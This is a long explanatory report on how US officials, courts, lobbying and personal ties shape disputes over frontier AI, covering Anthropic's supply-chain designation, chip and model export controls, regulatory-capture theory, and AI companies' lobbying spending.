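# How lobbying, personal ties and company rivalry shape government disputes over frontier AI

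## Which officials decide about frontier AI, and what companies want from them

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are trained on large datasets and can serve many purposes. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which designs the chips these models need, also belongs in the group when a dispute is about chips.

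A regulatory dispute is a contest between a company and a government, or between companies before a government, over a rule, a licence, a contract condition or a ban. Companies try to sway the outcome by lobbying (paid contact with officials), funding election campaigns, hiring people from government or lending it their own staff, and building personal relationships with decision-makers. What these efforts can achieve depends on the officials' powers. No American statute sets up a general licence for AI models, and according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), the executive branch has largely driven federal AI policy for the past two years. Its officials have mostly used powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as buying equipment and controlling exports.

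### Defence contracts and the supply-chain risk designation

The Secretary of Defense decides what the US military buys and on what terms. (The administration and court papers now also call the department the Department of War.) In July 2025 the department awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to four American AI companies, including Anthropic. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier that signs gives up its own limits on what the military does with its model, so the terms can matter more than the money. Hegseth issued the instruction by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. The court ruled against him on other points but accepted that the department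 is free to choose its vendor.

A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security. It goes further than a refusal to buy because it shuts the supplier out of certain government work, including work as a subcontractor. Under *Title 41—Public Contracts § 4713* of the U.S. Code, the head of an executive agency may exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. The agency head must first obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers, notify the supplier and give it 30 days to object. The agency head must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. An agency head who sees an urgent national security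 interest may exclude the supplier first and hear its objections afterwards.

The Pentagon has a parallel power under a section of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, which also lets it limit what it discloses. When officials limit disclosure, the statute bars review in federal court. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argued that this bar may protect only the decision to limit disclosure, and that Anthropic had several other ways to bring its case to court.

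Judges disagree about how much discretion these statutes give a secretary. Anthropic challenged designations under both. The California court struck down the title 10 designation in August 2026, and in September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the one under title 41. The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), attributes the difference to whether each statute requires a bad motive on the supplier's part. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that title 10 does, but it read title 41 as requiring only that the secretary's finding of risk be reasonable. It resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake. On that reading, a supplier with no hostile intent can still be a supply-chain risk. The question remains open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full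 court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The contracts themselves are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. The Congressional Research Service compares the $200 million award with the annualised revenue of more than $47 billion that Anthropic announced in May 2026. Anthropic could lose more business from other companies that sell to the military. It presented the D.C. Circuit with evidence of potential cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk despite Anthropic's win in California.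 Competitors can take over this business. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight companies in its classified systems, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic.

### Export controls on chips and on models

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending a technology abroad. The Commerce Department, led by Secretary Howard Lutnick, administers the controls that matter most for AI under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can decide customer by customer whom a chip maker may sell to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Commerce can also change the rules itself, and on 16 November it issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers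 rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which US law treats as an export to that person's home country. In the typical case, a chip firm may need a licence before it shows certain designs to a foreign engineer in its own California office. With an AI model the concept reaches far more people, because every user gets access to the technology in some form. In June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both inside and outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm adds that under such an order, a business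 that has built a model into its sales software or coding tools may face a deemed export whenever a foreign employee's request reaches the model, even indirectly. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort users by nationality.

Commerce has more freedom here than the Pentagon has in procurement. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies must justify their decisions and how courts review them. Anthropic won part of its California case under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the June order. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and the Congressional Research Service cites concern among analysts that the process behind the reversal was opaque. Congress could take some of these decisions away from Commerce. Lawmakers from both parties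 want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

### Testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It rests on the president's authority over the executive branch, since Congress has passed no law on the subject. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology,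 the parent body of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government.

The order rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, but law firms still told their clients to take it seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a framework "voluntary in form" with a good deal of institutional machinery behind it, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) suggests participation may become an industry norm. A developer that takes part risks some delay and shows the government an unreleased product, but it learns early whether officials see a problem. That early notice has some value because Commerce has a much more coercive tool, which it used against Anthropic ten days after the signing, though the stated concern in that case was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a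 refusal to cooperate.

### State law and federal preemption

States have legislated faster than Congress. New York and California have laws on frontier models, and Colorado has one on algorithmic discrimination. A company that operates nationally must comply with all of them unless federal law preempts (overrides) them. Congress can do this because the Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, but the president can still challenge it in court. Taft notes that one of Trump's earlier orders set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, and Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law. Justice Department lawyers choose which states' laws to challenge.

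How much companies gain from a federal law depends on how Congress words the preemption clause. If the federal rule is a ceiling, states may not go beyond it, so even a mild federal law overrides strict state ones. If it is a floor, stricter state laws survive and companies gain much less. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would have preempted certain state laws for a limited time. By November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, was reworking a bipartisan safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would displace only weaker state laws.

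### Federal Trade Commission investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and the president nominates its commissioners. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices, terms broad enough to cover a developer's safety claims and its deals with cloud providers. The commission can demand documents before it alleges a violation, and it can order companies across an industry to file reports. In January 2024 it used the second power to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. It needs a formal case to impose a remedy, but an investigation alone costs a company money and exposes its internal documents. Companies want investigations of themselves closed, while their rivals may want them opened. Outsiders have almost no way to contest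 either decision.

### Why access to these officials is valuable

Few people hold these powers, and Trump appointed and can overrule most of them. Changing a statute takes majorities in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, and a company's opponents can lobby the same legislators. To get a licence, a softer contract clause or a rewritten order, a company may need to persuade only one or two people, often in private and under a standard as loose as "reasonable". A single conversation is therefore far more likely to change the result than it is in Congress, and the sums involved are just as large.

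The testing order is an example of how access to the president can matter. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Very few people could have raised concerns with Trump directly that afternoon. He signed a scaled-back version twelve days later. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) mentions concerns that the earlier version could hinder American competitiveness.

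Going to court is slower than calling the right official, which matters to a company that is losing customers every day. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California within three weeks of suing, but the final judgment took from March to August. The export order on its models, by contrast, lasted only 18 days.

There are good reasons to give officials this much discretion. Danger from a new model can emerge within days, some of the evidence is secret, and judges are badly placed to assess it. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April 2026 to suspend Anthropic's designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. But the discretion that lets a secretary act quickly on a real threat also lets him act on a friend's word or a grudge, and outsiders may be unable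 to tell which happened.

That difficulty appears in all three main American cases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth moved to cut Anthropic off from government work after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In June 2026 Commerce issued its order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then withdrew it later that month.

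### What the November 2026 midterms change

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' count. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, Democrats will have the power to subpoena (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), which lets them demand records and compel people to testify (NPR 2026, *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*).

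While in the minority, House Democrats could only request information. Their committee leaders asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, and House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions. Republican chairs did some oversight too, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the chip licensing records. From January, Democrats, the party opposed to the president, will chair the House committees and decide whom to summon. The Los Angeles Times article *'Lawyer up'* (2026) reports plans to investigate the Trump family's business dealings and allegedly corrupt deals by administration officials. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has promised an investigation that covers Nvidia, Lutnick and the Commerce Department.

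Congressional subpoenas will probably put more pressure on companies than on officials. An executive who ignores one risks prosecution, but a cabinet secretary who does so is less likely to be prosecuted. The usual criminal remedy is a referral to the Justice Department, which answers to the same president as the secretary.

Trump's appointees keep the procurement and export powers until January 2029. Trump also keeps his veto, and Democrats lack both the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. National Law Review expects Congress to become far less likely to preempt state laws, which would continue to set the baseline, and it gives chip export controls some of the best odds of passing. While some proposals would shrink executive discretion, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's work on a model by "emergency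 order" after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power would give companies another reason to seek influence with the Secretary.

Nvidia has already adjusted to the new Congress. With Huang due to testify before House and Senate panels in early December, the company sought Democratic lobbyists and outside counsel.

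## Telling regulatory capture from persuasion, expertise and corruption

Nvidia's search for Democratic lobbyists after the midterms was legal and ordinary. If officials later decide in Nvidia's favour, critics may well call the decision regulatory capture, meaning that the industry's own actions led regulation to serve it rather than the public. To support that charge, critics need evidence both that the decision was bad for the public and that the industry's actions caused it.

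### Stigler's theory and a stricter definition

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation, which then operates "primarily for" their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. He thought an industry usually prefers barriers to cash because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He gave the example of the US quota on oil imports, which raised the country's petroleum bill by $5 billion or more a year and which its defenders justified as protecting supply in wartime. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served national defence more cheaply, since the Treasury would have kept the profits.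 Any measure that officials defend on security grounds can be tested the same way, by asking whether one less generous to the company would protect the country equally well.

Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. As he expected, limits were stricter where trucks competed most with railways, on short hauls. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations to a 7,000-pound load, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railway. However, states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a government that cared only about road damage would have done. The pattern was consistent with both railway influence and concern for the roads, so nobody could tell from it how far the railways had shaped any one state's law.

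Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A critical appreciation on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, with the line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object above all to the way Stigler and his followers deduced a policy's purpose from its actual effects. Every policy benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy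 moved away from that and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry deliberately pursued this change and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few cases pass the test for regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the American case that comes closest. Stigler noted that the Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy.

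Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, industry influence does so much damage that the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, the influence makes the regulation less useful, but the public still gains from having it. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture. The difference matters because weak capture calls for repairs, while people who allege capture often go straight to demanding abolition.

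### Bribery, persuasion, expertise and agreement

Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture does not specify a method of influence. Under it, industry can capture a regulator with campaign money, threats, arguments or a shared outlook. So showing that a company used persuasion or paid a bribe is not enough to determine whether it captured the regulator.

An official who takes a bribe for a decision commits a crime even if the decision was right, while capture can be legal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator for AI partly because industry might capture it, but grants that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one".

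In honest persuasion, a company gives an official accurate reasons that would be just as convincing from a stranger. The company influences the decision, but the public loses nothing, provided the company did not withhold contrary evidence.

Reliance on industry expertise is harder to classify because the official cannot fully check what the company says, and can be well informed and misled at the same time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who once worked on preventing cybercrime. The people it sent to a congressional hearing gave Congress a mixture of useful information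 and points that suited the company.

In a case of plain agreement, the official already held the company's view, so the company did not change the decision, though it may have had influence earlier. The same staffer said that companies support academics who already share their views, so they don't have to pay anyone to change their mind. A company could do the same with candidates for office or for a government post. Each official would then be sincere, but the company would have influenced who got to decide.

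### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts, alone or in small groups, in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, for example persuading officials that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China. They named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in ten. In nine they named information management, chiefly withholding facts about models and how companies build them. They named the social or intellectual status of AI executives in seven, and the media in seven. Only four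 experts thought donations and gifts were important at that point.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three raised competition, and one of them said regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

The study is good evidence of which methods informed people were watching in early 2024, but not of whether those methods worked. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a ready-made table may have suggested some of their answers. Interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which leaves no agreed standard for deciding when industry has diverted policy from its goals. Wei and colleagues set aside cases where industry influence might have benefited the public. The interviews also predate the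 main American disputes of 2025 and 2026, in which a few officials made the decisions.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the theory of information capture, the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 written comments that companies, universities, individuals and others had sent to federal agencies on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory, but add that industry has enormous advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.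 Companies that can explain their case in private meetings have less need to cite sources in public comments, so the result may only reflect that they do their persuading where researchers cannot count citations.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a much darker view. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, or companies evading or contesting the law. But a company that says regulation stifles innovation is making an argument, and Carpenter and Moss would want to know whether that argument made a policy worse. The count is better evidence of how widely companies try to influence policy than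 of how often they succeed.

### From access to outcome

In a single dispute, people usually infer capture from a sequence of events. Applied to Nvidia's chip sales, the reasoning runs:

1. Nvidia wanted permission to sell its H200 chips in China.
2. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had access to President Trump.
3. The administration gave permission.
4. Therefore the access caused the permission.

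Nobody disputes what Nvidia wanted in its case, but a company's aims can be hard to establish in other cases. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. Companies also ask for many things, and outsiders tend to notice a request only once officials have granted it.

Access to officials may be a result of agreement rather than a cause of it, since officials like to spend time with people who share their views. Access may also be routine. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because a refusal looks like a snub. A company's meeting with an official explains little if its opponents had meetings too.

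An apparent lobbying success can also amount to less than it seems. The administration allowed H200 sales, but only to approved customers. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An official who thanks a company for its views may be protecting the agency against a lawsuit.

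Even if all three premises are true, the official might still have made the same decision without ever meeting the company. A favourable decision is much stronger evidence of favouritism when it breaks with the official's usual practice than when it follows it. If an official would approve 70% of requests of a certain kind from any company, but 90% from a friend's company they favoured, an approval multiplies the odds of favouritism by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If the official normally approved 10% of such requests, and still 90% from a favoured company, an approval would multiply the odds by nine.

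Refused requests are useful evidence for the same reason. In the 70% example, one refusal cuts the odds of favouritism to a third of what they were (0.1/0.3), which outweighs several approvals. Journalists rarely hear about refusals, and companies have little reason to publicise them, so public evidence overstates how often access works.

Timing can show whether an official's view changed after a meeting. Trump's last-minute rejection of the earlier testing order suggests that David Sacks's reported concerns influenced him, but the timing is as consistent with a good argument as with personal loyalty.

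Comparing how officials treat different companies can help distinguish persuasion from favouritism. If two firms have equally strong cases but officials treat them differently, and only one has a friend in the White House, the friendship becomes a more plausible explanation. In the chip case, this evidence is mixed. The Commerce Department approved AMD's chips for Chinese buyers as well as Nvidia's, which makes a favour to Nvidia alone less likely, although Nvidia's lobbying may have opened the market to both.

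Internal documents are usually the best evidence. Drafts, staff recommendations and messages can show what officials thought before the company approached them, whether specialists objected, and what reason the decision-maker gave for overruling them. Starting in January, the House committees could use their new subpoena power to uncover such records.

Even a proven causal link would not be enough to establish capture, because the company might have persuaded the official to do something good for the public.

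### A good rule that profits its sponsor

Sometimes a rule protects the public and also enriches the company that asked for it. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians find such rules easy to support, since one group supplies the moral case and both help to pass them.

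The pattern is common in safety regulation. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to close or sell up. Large firms gained in both cases, and the public may have gained too.

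Suppose that a large AI developer supports a law requiring outside safety tests before release. It already runs similar tests, so complying would cost it little, while smaller competitors would have to spend much more. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suspected some large companies of wanting to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. If the tests prevent enough harm, the law is still worth having, whatever the developer's motive. Carpenter and Moss say that an industry's gain may be a by-product of regulation that serves the public.

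The law could still be weakly captured if the sponsor shaped some details to its own advantage. The way to find out is to ask which clauses a legislature would have written without the sponsor's help. A duty to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks has an obvious safety purpose, but a clause that lets only the sponsor's own auditor run the tests does not, and removing it would make the law better for everyone else. This test applies Stigler's tariff question to individual clauses.

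### Sacks, Anthropic and the charge of capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he wrote he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he also compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they build.

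Sacks, then the White House AI czar and a venture capitalist with technology investments, responded on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

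Clark called the attack "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some, according to The Decoder. In a statement the following week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of working with anyone serious about getting AI right and of "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", according to Market Briefs. Such statements cannot establish whether Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, since a company that was seeking it would say the same.

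Carpenter and Moss's standards are more useful. Sacks named a public interest, the health of startups, but he would need to show that the state laws do the public more harm than they prevent. He would also need to show that the laws favour Anthropic. A law that covers only the most capable models would burden Anthropic but not most startups. Finally, he would need evidence that states legislated because of Anthropic, and not because their own legislators were worried about AI. His post accused Anthropic and suggested a motive, but did not show any of this.

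The definitions also differ on whether sincerity matters. Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if the industry "actively and knowingly" pushes regulation away from the public interest. If Clark is as frightened as he says, Anthropic does not meet that condition, even if he is wrong about AI and even if the laws make the company richer. Wei and colleagues require only a policy that harms the public and results from industry influence, so a sincere but mistaken company can capture a regulator. Their definition is better for judging a policy, while Carpenter and Moss's is better for judging an accusation against a company, such as the one Sacks made.

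Anthropic does not appear to have captured the federal government, since both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against it within eight months of Sacks's post. But Sacks was talking about the states, so this is only indirect evidence against his claim.

Critics of the industry make the opposite charge, that deregulation results from capture. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced against the public interest. One of their examples resembles the current fight over state AI laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts. The essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes how industry interests complain of capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies' accusations are sincere.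 On this reading, Sacks's post was part of the industry's campaign against regulation.

The critics must meet the same standards as Sacks. An official who has always believed in light regulation simply agrees with technology investors, however much they like the result. Carpenter and Moss also consider deregulation by elected lawmakers less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency that has drifted from its legal duties. By that reasoning, a public vote in Congress to override state AI laws deserves less suspicion than an unexplained decision at the Commerce Department.

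### Two officials and one friend

Suppose two Commerce officials separately review the same application to export AI chips. They read the same file, apply the same rule and both approve it. One has a close friend at the chip company, but the friend never mentioned the application. It is not obvious that anything went wrong.

Nobody paid a bribe, and the company did nothing to influence either official. Both made the same decision, so the public was no worse off with the official who had the friend. Anyone who still objects must be objecting to something other than the result.

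The official with a friend at the company might have approved a weaker application too, in which case she got this decision right partly by luck. She may not know whether she would have, since friendship can affect how people read evidence without their noticing. Nobody could tell from a single decision, but a long series might show it if she refused the company's applications less often than her colleague did.

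The company's competitors have a different complaint, which is that neither they nor the public can tell whether she treated them fairly. She therefore has a good reason to disclose the friendship and pass the file to her colleague, even if she is completely fair. But AI is a small field in which many of the people who understand the technology know each other, so strict rules on friendship would keep some of the best-informed officials away from the decisions where their knowledge matters most.

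The example also leaves out the most likely effect of a friendship, because it gives both officials the same evidence. In practice, the official with a friend at the company would have heard more of the company's side. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that an AI executive's many relationships were "a key input into why they have more voice" in policy debates. A written record of the evidence and the reasons would let someone without such a friend check the decision, but in export cases Commerce rarely has to produce one for a court.

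## Lobbying and the drafting of bills

Companies must disclose part of what they spend on lobbying, while officials rarely have to record what their friends tell them. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports with Congress that anyone can read online. These reports are the best public evidence of lobbying, though they leave out a good deal.

### What the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers

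Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person is a client's lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact for the client and, over three months, spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying, including preparation. A lobbying firm must register a client that pays it more than $3,500 for lobbying in a quarter. A company with in-house lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. All the large AI developers spend far more than these amounts.

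Each report gives a single spending total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also names the lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The company does not have to name the officials it met, date the meetings or reveal what it asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a bill does not show whether the company supports it. Companies do not split the total by issue, so any estimate of spending on AI alone depends on how the analyst divides it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

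A chief executive who phones the president now and then spends far less than 20% of his time on lobbying, so he does not have to register. His company should include the cost of his time in the lobbying total it reports, but it need not mention the call. A consultant who advises a company on whom to approach and what to say, but never approaches anyone, does not have to register either. The Act does not apply to most conversations with career civil servants, including the staff who process chip licences, because it covers only contacts with Congress, the White House, political appointees and the most senior officials. It also excludes testimony to Congress, answers to an official's written request for specific information, grants to think tanks and advertising aimed at voters.

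### What the companies spend

The table shows reported federal lobbying in 2026, in millions of dollars. The third-quarter column covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which all set company records that quarter.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | – |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 | – |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 2.69 | – |
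| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and from Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies. Most of the second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

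The older technology companies still spend the most. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, but it also lobbies on child safety, privacy and energy. The AI developers' spending is growing faster from a much lower base. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and about ten times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The six companies in the table other than Amazon together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, by Fortune's (2026) count, which is more than one for every two members of Congress.

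According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), Anthropic lobbied in the third quarter on a children's online safety bill, chip export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other. Nvidia lobbied on issues including export controls, competition policy and quantum computing.

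### Two totals for one quarter

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three totals in the table add up to $5.79 million. Most of the press reported nearly $6 million.

Accounting differences cannot explain the gap, though Infobae attributes it to them. Nvidia used a definition of lobbying from the tax code, which the Act permits, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the Act's own. The tax definition includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public on legislation but covers fewer federal officials, so Nvidia's figure is not strictly comparable with the other two. The choice of definition affects the number each company files, but the same three filed numbers always add up to the same total.

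The Project On Government Oversight reports a 23% rise from the second quarter to the third, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million (7.5 ÷ 1.23). The companies' own totals for that quarter sum to $4.42 million. The gap is therefore about $1.7 million in both quarters, which suggests that the Project's higher count includes a steady extra cost.

Fees for outside lobbying firms could explain a steady gap between published totals and a company's own reports, since companies often pay these fees as a fixed retainer. A company with its own lobbyists must include the fees in its total, and each outside firm reports the same money as income from that client. Anyone who adds the firms' reports to the company's counts the fees twice. Nvidia's figures show a similar gap. Infobae reports $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, but Nvidia's quarterly totals in the table add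 up to $4.7 million.

If this explanation is right, the lower total is correct. The explanation rests on arithmetic alone, but anyone can test it by checking whether the outside firms' reports for the three clients show fees totaling about $1.7 million. Spending rose sharply by either total, by 23% or 31%.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying often works as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, because it supplies research and drafting that their small staffs have no time for. A lobbyist who provides a finished bill saves the staff a large amount of this work.

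On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill on frontier AI. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

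Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

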